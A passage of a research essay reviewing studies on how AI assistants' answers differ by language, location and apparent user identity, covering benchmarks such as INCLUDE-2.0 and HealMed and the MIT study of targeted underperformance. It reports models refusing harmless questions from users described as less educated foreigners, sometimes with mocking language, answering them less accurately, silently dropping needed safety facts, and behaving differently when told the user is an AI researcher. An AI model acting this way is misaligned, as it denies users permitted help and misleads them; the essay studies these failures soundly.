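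The original analysis is by Tomek Rudzki, in *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't*, which Peec AI published in February 2026. Peec AI sells software that companies use to track how often assistants mention them. Rudzki examined over 10 million prompts and 20 million background searches, keeping only cases where the language matched the user's location, such as Polish prompts from Poland. For prompts in languages other than English, 43% of the searches were in English. About 78% of the prompts led to at least one English search, ranging from 66% for Spanish to 94% for Turkish. (The article also has a sentence implying that every non-English session included one, which conflicts with the 78%.)

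Rudzki gives the example of a Polish user asking for the best auction sites. ChatGPT recommended eBay and other global platforms and either left out Allegro, which dominates the Polish market, or put it far down the list. A Polish web search would very likely turn up Allegro, so the assistant may do worse here than the web search it replaces.

The evidence has weaknesses because Peec AI profits when businesses worry about their visibility, and its prompts probably lean towards shopping and brands. Searching in English can also be the right choice, since it gives a Turkish speaker asking about a rare disease access to far more medical research. ChatGPT usually combines English and local-language searches. English searches are most likely to do harm when the question is about something local.

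These findings don't necessarily conflict with those from Johns Hopkins. An assistant can retrieve mostly English pages and still favour the few in the user's language when it writes its answer. The language it searches in limits which pages it can draw on.

The websites that AI systems cite can also change quickly. On 23 May 2026 ChatGPT switched many German users' answers from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.5, and within 48 hours the distribution of cited websites shifted by 47%, according to the search analytics firm SISTRIX, which collected 100,000 German-language answers a day. Citations of the newspaper *Die Welt* roughly doubled and those of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* more than doubled, while the jobs site Indeed lost almost half of its citations. Most of the change favoured German sources, although the largely English-language forum Reddit gained the most. SISTRIX can't tell whether the new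 model caused the shift, because OpenAI may have changed the search system at the same time.

ChatGPT changed again in August, when GPT-5.6 began reading about 24 sources per prompt instead of 12 and searching in several rounds much more often, according to Peec AI. The 43% figure from February may therefore no longer hold. More than half of ChatGPT's active users on consumer plans now write mainly in languages other than English, according to OpenAI figures in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English*, so such a change affects a very large number of people, but it may not affect them equally. An assistant looking for local sources in German can use well-funded newspapers and specialist sites, while many languages of poorer countries have far fewer such sources.

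### What translation can repair

In cross-language learning, a model learns a fact from text in one language and can use it in another. This works best for facts that appear widely in at least one large language and is much less dependable for other facts. The ECLeKTic test set asks questions whose answers come from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. Pei and colleagues note that models do worse on these questions in the other languages. Facts therefore don't transfer reliably even when the training text contains them.

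Models use information from another language much better when they can read it in a supplied text than when they have to recall it. When Pei and colleagues supplied the source article, models answered ECLeKTic questions noticeably better, even though the article and the question were in different languages. Translating the article first improved the results further. The test covered only fairly well-resourced languages, so the task was easier than it would be with Bavarian.

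For the Cantonese questions, answers based on a Mandarin translation shared more wording with the reference answers, but the share judged correct rose for only one of the six models and fell slightly for the other five. The models could already read Cantonese well enough but had lacked the page they needed, so better search could matter more than better translation for languages like this. Swahili may be different, given how much accuracy fell when Ki and colleagues translated a document into it.

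Wikipedia editors use translation too, mostly to bring material from large editions into small ones. Pei and colleagues inspected 497 pairs of pages in which the Bavarian version was longer than the German one, and found that more than half of the Bavarian pages were still nearly direct translations. Pages like these let people read about the wider world in their own language, but a model can't learn anything about Bavaria from them that it couldn't have learned from German text.

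## How the language and place of a question change the answer

When someone asks an assistant about Ethiopia in Amharic and gets a wrong answer, the assistant may have handled Amharic badly, or it may not have the fact in any language. If the language is the problem, a user who also knows English can switch to it, and a developer can train the model on more Amharic. Neither step helps if the fact is missing, because someone has to write it down or get it into the model's training text or search results.

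The *International AI Safety Report* gives scores of 79% for everyday US culture and 12% for Ethiopian culture, both from BLEnD, a 2024 benchmark. These scores show how badly the models of that time did on Ethiopia, but they don't show on their own which failure caused the low score.

One way to isolate the effect of language is to ask questions that need no outside facts. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 this way in 12 languages. One item gives the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. Native speakers scored 94–98% in every language. GPT-4o scored 94% in Spanish, 92% in Catalan, 82% in English and 59% in Japanese. All three models did worst in Japanese and second worst in Greek, and none did best in English.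 These models are now old, but the results show that accuracy doesn't depend only on the amount of text in a language, since there is far more Japanese text online than Catalan.

### A test in 91 languages

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tests models on both languages and local facts. It has over 220,000 multiple-choice questions from school, university, professional and licensing exams in 91 languages and 86 countries, compared with BLEnD's 13 languages and 16 countries. Native speakers checked the questions, and GPT-5.5 translated each one into English, so every model answers the same question in two languages. A model that is right in English and wrong in Amharic probably has the fact but handles Amharic poorly, while one that is wrong in both probably lacks the fact.

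GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into four kinds, according to the knowledge they require:

- Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere, like a question about a law of physics.
- Region-conditional questions have different answers in different countries, like a question about the speed limit or the voting age.
- Region-anchored questions ask for a widely documented fact about a place, such as a major event in its history.
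- Region-embedded questions ask for a fact that mostly local sources record, such as the name of a traditional instrument.

The table compares the average score of four frontier models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7) with that of Qwen 3-32B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Guessing would score 25%.

| Kind of question | Frontier models, original language | Frontier models, English | Qwen 3-32B, original language | Qwen 3-32B, English |
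|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | 77.2% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 71.6% |
| Region-conditional | 73.7% | 68.4% | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Region-anchored | 83.8% | 81.7% | 62.7% | 72.6% |
| Region-embedded | 69.3% | 60.8% | 43.1% | 45.1% |

Across all questions in their original languages, the three larger frontier models scored between 74.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 79.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash). The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.1%, and the best open-weight model, Gemma 4-31B, scored 67.3%.

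On average, frontier models score 14.5 points lower on facts about a place that mostly local sources record than on widely documented ones, and open-weight models score 14.4 points lower. So a model can do very well on a country's famous history and much worse on what people there learn from each other or from local books. This fits the earlier evidence that models learn rare facts poorly.

Which language gets better answers depends on the model. On questions tied to a region, all four frontier models did better in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 points, while 18 of the 20 open-weight models did better in English, by up to 11 points. Much of the open-weight models' trouble seems to come from the language itself, since they often got a question right in English but wrong in the original language, almost as often with universal facts as with regional ones.

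Romanou and colleagues used the region-agnostic questions to check whether larger models handle other languages better. Larger open-weight models were more accurate overall but didn't reliably have a smaller gap between English and the original language. In the Gemma 3 family, the gap falls from 9.2 points at 4 billion parameters to 4.0 points at 27 billion, but in the Apertus family it is 9.2 points at both 8 billion and 70 billion. Size may well help, but the test includes too few model families to be sure.

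### Facts that models miss in both languages

Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models, taken together, do no better than guessing in either the original language or English. Among region-anchored and region-embedded questions, 13.6% are knowledge-dark.

| Country | Region-anchored and region-embedded questions | Share that are dark |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 5,708 | 34.2% |
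| Nigeria | 8,406 | 30.0% |
| Ethiopia | 2,013 | 25.3% |
| Iran | 7,175 | 16.8% |
| Kenya | 2,189 | 15.2% |

Ghana and Nigeria have the highest shares among countries with many questions. Qatar, Israel and Hungary also exceed 30%, but they have fewer than 260 questions each, so their figures are much less certain.

The best assistant might still get a dark question right. Most of the 23 models are open-weight, and some are very small. If only the four frontier models and one other answered a question correctly, the score would be 5 out of 23, or 22%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. The share of facts that nobody could get from any current model is therefore probably smaller than 13.6%.

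The models gave significantly fewer right answers than guessing would produce on about half of the dark questions in Ghana and Nigeria, so they must have tended to choose the same wrong options. They may have relied on the same misconception, but the answer key could also be wrong for some of these questions.

### What the exam scores can't show

On a multiple-choice exam, a model can sometimes eliminate the implausible options without knowing the fact. People don't normally give an assistant four answers to choose from, so its ordinary answers about local matters could be worse than its exam scores. But a commercial assistant can also search the web, which could make its answers better.

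Each language also has its own exams, with different subjects and levels of difficulty, so Romanou and colleagues warn against using the scores to compare what models know about different languages or countries. For example, the best model scored 94.8% in Turkish but only 31.7% in Galician. Galician is closely related to Portuguese and Spanish, so the low score seems more likely to come from a very hard exam or errors in the answer key than from models failing to understand the language.

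The warning also applies to the dark questions, since about 87% of the Ghanaian exam questions are region-anchored or region-embedded, compared with about 7% of the Hungarian ones. The high figures for Ghana and Nigeria fit research showing that there is little online material about African countries, but they don't show that Ghana is exactly twice as badly served as Iran.

The translations are another weakness, because nobody checked all of them. If GPT-5.5 mistranslated a local term, other models would do worse in English even if they had the relevant knowledge. One sign of this is that Gemini 3.5 Flash did 5.6 points better in the original languages even on region-agnostic questions, where local knowledge shouldn't help. About 28,000 questions concern language and linguistics, and some of these, such as a question about Yoruba grammar, may make little sense in English.

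The result also depends on how GPT-5.5 sorted the questions, and its sorting agreed with human annotators on about 80% of a sample of 100. The definition of region-embedded knowledge is also partly circular, because it covers facts that English sources rarely mention, and models trained largely on English would be expected to find those facts hard. The drop of 14.5 points is still useful because it measures how much harder these facts are for the models.

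The averages also give every language equal weight, so Tangale, a small Nigerian language, counts as much as Bengali. They measure how well a model does across languages rather than how well it serves the average user.

### How weak language skills can hide local knowledge

Most open-weight models score higher in English. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Masked Advantage* that such scores combine two opposing effects. Most models understand English better than other languages, which favours asking in English, even about local matters. But local facts appear mainly in local-language text, so a model may recall them more easily when the question is in that language.

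They tested about 80 models in 13 languages other than English, using questions about the local culture and questions that had nothing to do with culture. Each model answered both sets in English and in the local language. The culture-free questions show how much a model loses by leaving English, and the researchers subtract this from the result for the cultural ones:

- local gap = ability on cultural questions in the local language − ability on the same questions in English;
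- global gap = ability on culture-free questions in the local language − ability on the same questions in English;
- knowledge gap = local gap − global gap.

They couldn't simply use percentages of right answers, because the cultural questions might be harder than the others. Instead they estimated a difficulty *b* for each question and an ability *θ* for each model on each set of questions in each language, using this formula:

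chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

The formula assumes that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty, so *b* cancels out when one compares a model's results in two languages.

Krikri-8B, a version of Llama adapted for Greek, does worse in Greek than in English on questions where culture is irrelevant (a global gap of −0.44), but better in Greek on questions about Greek culture (a local gap of +0.39). The knowledge gap is the difference between the two, 0.39 − (−0.44) = 0.83. If Krikri had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, its chance in Greek would be about 39% for a culture-free question and about 60% for one about Greek culture.

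In the results that Zhang and colleagues highlight, the global gap was never positive and averaged −0.79. The average local gap was positive for Chinese and French but negative or near zero for most other languages. The knowledge gap, however, was positive in 98% of cases. For Telugu and Nepali, the languages in the study with the fewest resources, the global gap averaged −1.22 and the knowledge gap averaged 0.95. Models answered cultural questions in these two languages slightly worse than in English, but much better than their general weakness in the languages would suggest.

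Translation could exaggerate this finding. The culture-free questions were translated from English into the local language, and the cultural questions from the local language into English, so a clumsy translation of either kind would make the knowledge gap look bigger. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by having native speakers discard poor translations of the cultural questions. The advantage is also larger for models built in the region. On Chinese questions, models from China had an average knowledge gap of 1.44, compared with 0.74 for the others. Bad translations are unlikely to explain that difference, because every model was given the same translations.

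The INCLUDE-2.0 scores show the same pattern. Qwen 3-32B scored 7.3 points lower in the original language than in English on region-agnostic questions, but only 2.0 points lower on region-embedded ones, which depend on local facts. Frontier models scored about 2 points higher in the original language on region-agnostic questions and 8.5 points higher on region-embedded ones. In both cases, scores in the original language improved by 5 to 7 points relative to English when the questions depended on local facts.

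These results matter for inequality because only bilingual people can choose the language that works better for each question. They may also encourage developers, since improving a model's Telugu could give users access to facts about the region that the model has already learned. But Zhang and colleagues included no African languages other than Arabic, and they dropped any model that scored 35% or less on any set of questions. Their results therefore provide little evidence about languages in which models can barely function. In Oromo, which tens of millions of people speak, the best model in INCLUDE-2.0 scored 27%.

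### How models learn new facts

Exams mostly cover old knowledge, but people also ask about new laws, prices and diseases. In *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied how models learn new information. They used 100 made-up facts about the future, so that no model could already know them. One was that people in 2048 would track their health with "genetic analytics". They translated the facts into 16 other languages with Google Translate. Seven of the 17 languages were low-resource: Tamil, Mongolian, Welsh, Swahili, Zulu, Turkmen and Scottish Gaelic.

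In the study's March 2025 preprint, GPT-4o-mini needed three rounds of extra training to reach about 80% accuracy in the high-resource languages and eight in the low-resource ones. More training raised accuracy above 90% in the high-resource languages, but accuracy stayed at around 80% in the low-resource ones.

The facts also transferred poorly between languages. After being trained on them in English, GPT-4o-mini answered 97% of questions correctly in English but only 19% in Zulu. It did better when the researchers put the facts in the prompt, roughly as retrieval does, instead of training the model on them. A Zulu speaker asking about recent news may therefore depend more than an English speaker on whether the assistant searches for it.

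The researchers then gave the models conflicting facts in two languages and asked about them in other languages. When the conflict was between English and Turkmen, GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the English version 70% of the time on average. Both versions were invented, so the English one was no more credible. Sharma and colleagues found a similar preference for English in their experiments with conflicting documents.

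The preprint and the version Wang and colleagues published in *PNAS* in December 2025 also report that models resist false information better in higher-resource languages. Peking University Shenzhen Graduate School's *Assistant Professor Zhaoya Gong Publishes in PNAS* (2025) attributes the differences partly to the balance of the training data and to how models split text into tokens. However, the preprint tested only two small, old models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and machine translation into languages like Turkmen may have made some facts harder to learn. The 19% for Zulu probably understates what a current frontier model could do, but any model that learns from uneven data could plausibly struggle to carry a fact from one language to another.

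### Open-ended answers

Most of what people ask an assistant has no single right answer. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, based on real conversations with chatbots. They translated the requests from English into Hindi, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew, and had five small or medium-sized models answer each one ten times. Another model, Command A, scored the answers out of five.

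All five models did best in English. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. This held even for the Aya models, which Cohere trained specifically for multilingual use. The larger Aya model did, however, vary less between languages than the smaller one.

Command A might have given the English answers higher scores just because they were in English. To check this, Jain and Chopra translated some of the English answers into Hindi and some of the Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, even when Command A read them in Hindi. This is good evidence that the original Hindi answers really were worse, rather than marked down for their language. The check doesn't cover Swahili or Hebrew, though, and a model's score doesn't show whether the advice would have helped anyone.

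Scores from human judges can also be hard to compare across languages. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), medical experts scored Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to 30 health questions higher in Swahili (0.68) than in French (0.52). Different experts marked each language, so the Swahili experts may have been more generous. GPT-5.5 marked the English answers, so those scores are even harder to compare with the rest.

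The content of the answers also changed with the language. When Jain and Chopra translated all the answers into English, the judge could usually still identify the original language from the cultural context in the answers, even though the questions didn't mention any culture. That context can be useful, for example when a Hindi answer about starting a business assumes Indian institutions, but it is less useful if the Hindi speaker lives in London.

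### Questions about places

Place can also affect the answer when the language stays the same. For *The silicon gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini between March and May 2025. In each, the model had to choose between two countries, states, cities or neighbourhoods, as in "Which country has smarter people, Germany, or Brazil?", and the prompt allowed only a place name as an answer. The queries covered 311 kinds of comparison, on subjects from beauty and pizza to the growth of the tech sector.

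Kerche and Graham (2026) report in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* that ChatGPT tended to favour rich places. When asked where people are happier or smarter, or where there is more innovation, it usually chose American, Western European or some East Asian places. It ranked almost all low-income countries, especially those in Africa, near the bottom for how smart their people are. Its rankings of neighbourhoods within London, New York and Rio de Janeiro closely followed existing social and racial divides.

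This method differs from ordinary use because people rarely ask questions like this and forbid any explanation. Someone who asked an assistant which country has smarter people would probably get a caution about stereotypes instead of a name. A forced choice can also turn a slight preference into a firm ranking. If a model gave Germany a 51% chance and Brazil 49%, and the software always picked the more likely word, the answer would be Germany every time. Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses ambiguity and nuance, but argue that it helps to expose bias.

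The study shows that the model associates wealth with good qualities, which could affect its advice about where to study, travel or invest. But the study doesn't test such advice. It also doesn't measure how often the model gets facts wrong, since many of the questions have no correct answer.

Other studies are better for judging factual accuracy. Kerche and colleagues cite WorldBench, a 2024 project that found models less accurate about countries with lower economic indicators, particularly those in sub-Saharan Africa. In *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026) tested local knowledge with over 12,000 questions drawn from census data, local news and social media. They found that performance depended strongly on the type of source, and that models had serious trouble with numbers in questions based on structured data, so a model might describe a town's character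 well but get its population wrong.

A good score for a language doesn't guarantee good answers in every place where people speak it. In INCLUDE-2.0, asking region-specific questions in Chinese instead of English raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points for mainland China but lowered it by 1.2 for Hong Kong.

### Medical answers in nine languages

Medicine is a useful subject for testing how language affects answers because the right answer is often the same everywhere and a mistake can do harm. *HealMed* (HealMed Research Team, 2026) contains 1,000 medical questions in English and their translations into eight other languages. Two bilingual medical experts reviewed each translation. The test includes exam questions, pairs of statements whose logical relationship the model has to identify, and open questions, with answers scored out of five by another model.

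| Language | Average fall in accuracy from English, 14 models | Open answers scoring below 3 out of 5, 10 models |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 10.3% |
| German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese | 2.1–6.5 points | 17.4% |
| Thai | 5.9 points | 22.8% |
| Swahili | 15.4 points | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 28.9 points | 59.7% |

Accuracy in Thai was about the same as in Japanese and Chinese, although the researchers class Thai as a lower-resource language. In the open answers, the most common problem in Swahili and Zulu was poor medical terminology, which affected half of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu ones. In Zulu, 31% of the answers were in the wrong language or mixed languages. Low safety scores were less common, at 17% in Swahili and 23% in Zulu.

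*Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* found a similar pattern in Turkish. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini all gave worse answers in Turkish than in English, and the difference was largest for empathy and smallest for safety. Assistants may avoid dangerous advice more consistently than they explain things well.

Large gaps between languages aren't inevitable. In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, GPT-4o and the medical model Meditron3 diagnosed 4,917 cases about equally well in ten languages. Each of those languages makes up at least about 1% of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train models. Models can apparently learn medical knowledge from English text and apply it in other languages, provided they were trained on enough text in those languages.

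HealMed also compared its reviewed questions with the original machine translations. For Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the experts' corrections changed accuracy by 4 to 6 points on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. These changes are about as large as some of the differences between English and the original languages in INCLUDE-2.0, which relies on unreviewed translations, but they are far too small to explain the 29-point fall in Zulu.

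The marks for open answers deserve more caution, because the team compared the AI model that graded them with medical experts in only three languages. The model and the experts agreed well in Thai but poorly in Japanese, and nobody checked Swahili or Zulu. All the questions were also first written in English, so the test can't show whether a model knows which medicines a clinic in rural South Africa stocks.

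These averages combine models that performed very differently. The five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the higher-resource languages. They averaged 79–84% in these three languages, while no open-weight or specialised medical model averaged more than 60%. GPT-5.4's open-ended answers scored slightly higher in the three languages than in the others, at 4.35 against 4.31 out of five. For speakers of these languages, the choice of model could matter more than the language they ask in.

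## How answers change with who appears to be asking

Two people can ask an assistant the same question in the same language and get different answers, because the assistant may have clues about who they are. People mention their jobs or schooling, many assistants save notes from earlier chats, and spelling and grammar can suggest where someone grew up. A model could use these clues to explain things better, but it could also give some people worse answers.

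### The MIT study

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) of MIT put short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions and measured how the models' answers changed. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all from the first half of 2024, so the numbers are not a guide to today's assistants.

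The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country. One described Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard PhD. Another described Alexei, who came from a small Russian village, had little schooling, and liked fishing and fixing old cars. Each model also answered the questions without a biography, as a control.

To isolate the effect of schooling, the researchers made two pairs of biographies, one for an American and one for an Iranian. The biographies in each pair differed only in education. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

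| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
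| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude's SciQ results show that two traits together can lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Compared with its score for an educated American, Claude scored 2.4 points lower for a less educated American, about the same for an educated Iranian, and about 25 points lower for a less educated Iranian. But the size of the drop depended heavily on the user's biography. With a different set of biographies, Claude scored about 80% for less educated Iranians and 83–85% for less educated Chinese users.

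GPT-4 showed no significant differences in the matched pairs. Llama's SciQ score fell more with the educated American's biography than with the less educated American's, which suggests that any biography could lower its score. The MIT News article *Study* describes significant drops in all three models on both tests, but the detailed results are less uniform. The clearest general finding is that all three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA with the biographies of less educated people and of non-native speakers than with no biography.

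Claude's refusals followed a similar pattern. It declined to pick an answer 3.6% of the time without a biography, 3.0% for less educated Americans, 3.8% for educated foreigners and 10.9% for less educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama did not refuse any of these groups more often than they refused questions without a biography. Refusals also lower accuracy because they don't count as correct answers.

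The researchers read Claude's refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of those to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. Claude wouldn't tell a user described as a less educated Russian which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, and offered to chat about fishing instead. When the question came without a user biography, Claude answered "nuclear". An extended version of the paper by Poole-Dayan and colleagues also includes replies in mock broken English, some of which contain the right answer.

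The effect of such differences on knowledge inequality depends on their size. In the invented example, the poor group's old sources are right 40% of the time and its assistant is right 75% of the time, and the assistant adds about 3.4 right answers per hundred questions. If the assistant were 3 points less accurate for this group, it would still add 3.1. If it were 25 points less accurate, it would add only 1.0, less than the rich group's gain of 1.7, and the gap between the two groups would widen.

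### Dialect and non-native English

An obvious objection to the MIT study is that few people give their life story before asking a science question, but their writing styles still differ.

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used software to rewrite multiple-choice questions in six varieties of English, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. The accuracy of three small or older models usually fell, mostly by less than 6 points. The paper also reports a fall of up to 20%, but only on questions the model had answered correctly in standard American English. Any rewording can turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and this method counts only the losses. For example, Gemma 2B scored 34.1% on one test in both standard and Singaporean English, but this method gives a loss of 21.6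 points.

Much of the loss came from a few grammatical features. "Y'all", leaving out "is" or "are", and using "it" where standard English has "there" each accounted for at least 45% of the loss on the questions where they applied. This looks more like trouble parsing a sentence than a reaction to the person who wrote it.

Non-native phrasing can also lower the quality of longer answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a model to translate real users' writing requests from Chinese into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but poorly organised requests with limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses.

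Zhou and colleagues rated five aspects of each request's English on a four-point scale. For most aspects, one extra point was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. A model ten times larger gained about 0.21 points, so the difference between the worst and best ratings on the most important aspect was associated with a larger gain than a tenfold increase in size. Some of this effect is hard to call unfair, because one aspect was how fully the request developed its ideas, and a vague request is harder for anyone to fulfil. Another model scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

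*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of stated identity and dialect by asking two small open-weight models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. In some prompts, the user said he was Black, White or Singaporean, and in others he used phrases from African American English or Singlish. One of the models, Gemma 3 12B, was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White, while dialect had no such effect.

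Haq and Saldías attribute the refusals to safety training, but only 38 of these 1,743 responses refused outright, and most of the others were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma gave 630 evasive responses when the user said he was Black, about 850 in total for the other two stated identities, and 95 for a standard English prompt with no biography. The introductions may therefore have caused much of the problem by making an odd request more confusing. The experiment also used only one artificial phrase for each dialect.

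### Memory and past conversations

The MIT set-up is more realistic for assistants that remember their users, because a saved note about the user can work much like a biography. Real chat histories can affect answers even without such a note.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added a new question to the end of each of 8,011 conversations between real people and chatbots, as if the same person had asked it. Llama 3 gave Black and White users significantly different answers to a little under half of the medical questions. It was more likely to advise Black users to seek medical attention, although a doctor had checked that the right advice didn't depend on who had the symptoms.

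The study measured consistency rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show which group got worse advice. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical questions on which the models' answers were least certain, where a slight influence can matter most. People's conversations differ in topic as well as style, so style may not explain the whole difference.

For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 Americans paste the same prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. The answers varied more than in ordinary tests, which don't use personal accounts. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared 93% of the time in the ordinary tests and 35% in people's accounts. In a separate simulation, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower on a general knowledge test when it had a user's profile or chat history. The researchers didn't report whether answers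 worsened more for disadvantaged users.

Personal information can reduce accuracy even when it doesn't put a particular group at a disadvantage. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), factual accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added more of a user's history to the prompt. When there is a bias, the group it favors varies. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with user memories and found that several of the stronger ones interpreted emotional situations more accurately for advantaged users. But in *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), a medical version of Llama predicted drug side effects less accurately for postgraduates than for people with less education.

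More recent models still answer differently depending on who appears to be asking. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told 24 models that the user was a well-known AI researcher. Most reported less confidence in their own behaviour than with ordinary users, and newer versions weren't consistently less affected. The latest Claude and GPT models almost never mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, so reading it wouldn't reveal the effect. The study didn't test factual accuracy.

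Models therefore still changed their answers in 2026 depending on who appeared to be asking, but the large drops in accuracy that the MIT team found may not have persisted. None of these later studies repeated the MIT test on a leading 2026 model.

### Simpler words or fewer facts

Multiple-choice tests also differ from conversation because a model that only has to pick an option can't leave out a warning. In an ordinary answer, it can omit one and still say only true things, so the user has no false statement to notice.

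*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. For each decision, it listed two or three facts the user needed, then checked whether answers from five models included them. The table shows how often an answer left out at least one of these facts, with and without a saved note that the user "prefers short, simple answers".

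| Model | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Users who had asked for brevity probably didn't mean that the assistant should drop safety warnings. Three of the models also omitted needed facts more often when the user was described as anxious and bad with numbers, even with no request for shorter answers. The increase was 7 to 12 points compared with irrelevant notes.

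Short answers can still include important facts. When a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator, Gemini's 23-word answer included the warning to keep it at a distance. Stating the same facts more simply can help someone who would struggle with a long answer, but a missing fact can leave them worse off even if the rest is clear. A fair test therefore has to check for the facts separately from the style, as Cahyono did, although he relied on AI models to write the scenarios and judge the answers.

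He also tested two remedies on a harder case, in which the saved notes described an anxious user who liked brevity and the user also asked the assistant to keep things simple. When instructed never to omit important information, the models disclosed gaps more often, but Gemini still left out a needed fact in 58% of its answers, down from 68%. Having the models list the essential points before they saw the user's profile restored more of the missing content in four of the five models.

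Adapting answers to a person's needs can help, but people who don't match the stereotype of someone with those needs may benefit less. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models questions from an online eating disorder community, with and without information about the user. The answers were 10 to 14 points safer, on a 100-point scale, when the user had disclosed an eating disorder. But safety also varied with race, gender and especially body size, in ways that fit the stereotype that eating disorders mostly affect thin White women.

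### Why a model might answer some people worse

One possible cause is training models to give answers people like. Human raters compare answers, and those who don't know a subject may prefer an answer that confirms what they already believe. Models trained on these preferences could learn to repeat misconceptions to people who seem less knowledgeable. This fits some of the MIT results, since GPT-4 and Llama did significantly worse for less educated users on the TruthfulQA questions designed to trick models, but not on the others.

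Models may also be imitating their training text, which includes people talking down to foreigners and stories in which uneducated characters sound uneducated. When Alexei asked how to beat inflation, Claude replied that in "my village" people didn't worry about such complicated matters. It seems to have continued the biography in Alexei's voice instead of answering him, and an answer in character may be wrong because the character wouldn't know the right one. The MIT prompts may have encouraged this by putting the biography directly before the question without explaining its purpose.

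Safety training could also make a model overcautious with people who seem vulnerable. Claude refused to answer questions from less educated users from Iran or Russia about topics such as nuclear power, drugs and female health, and sometimes said it didn't want to mislead someone with their background. But refusing to discuss nuclear power with an Iranian could also reflect suspicion about how the person might use the answer.

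These explanations predict different mistakes, so experiments could help to separate them:

- If raters' preferences are to blame, the errors should match what the user probably believes, and they should be rarer in a copy of the model saved before that stage of training.
- Imitation should already affect the earlier copy, and it should weaken if the prompt says that the biography describes the user and tells the model to answer as itself.
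- Overcautious safety training should produce refusals and vague answers on sensitive topics, but few wrong answers to harmless questions.

Researchers would also need to add irrelevant text of the same length and style as the biography, to check whether any added text would have the same effect. The drop in accuracy may have more than one cause. In the MIT study, Claude's refusal rate rose by about 7 points for less educated foreigners, but its SciQ accuracy fell by 11 to 26 points for less educated Iranian and Chinese users, so refusals alone probably don't explain the drop.

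## Who uses assistants and which version they get

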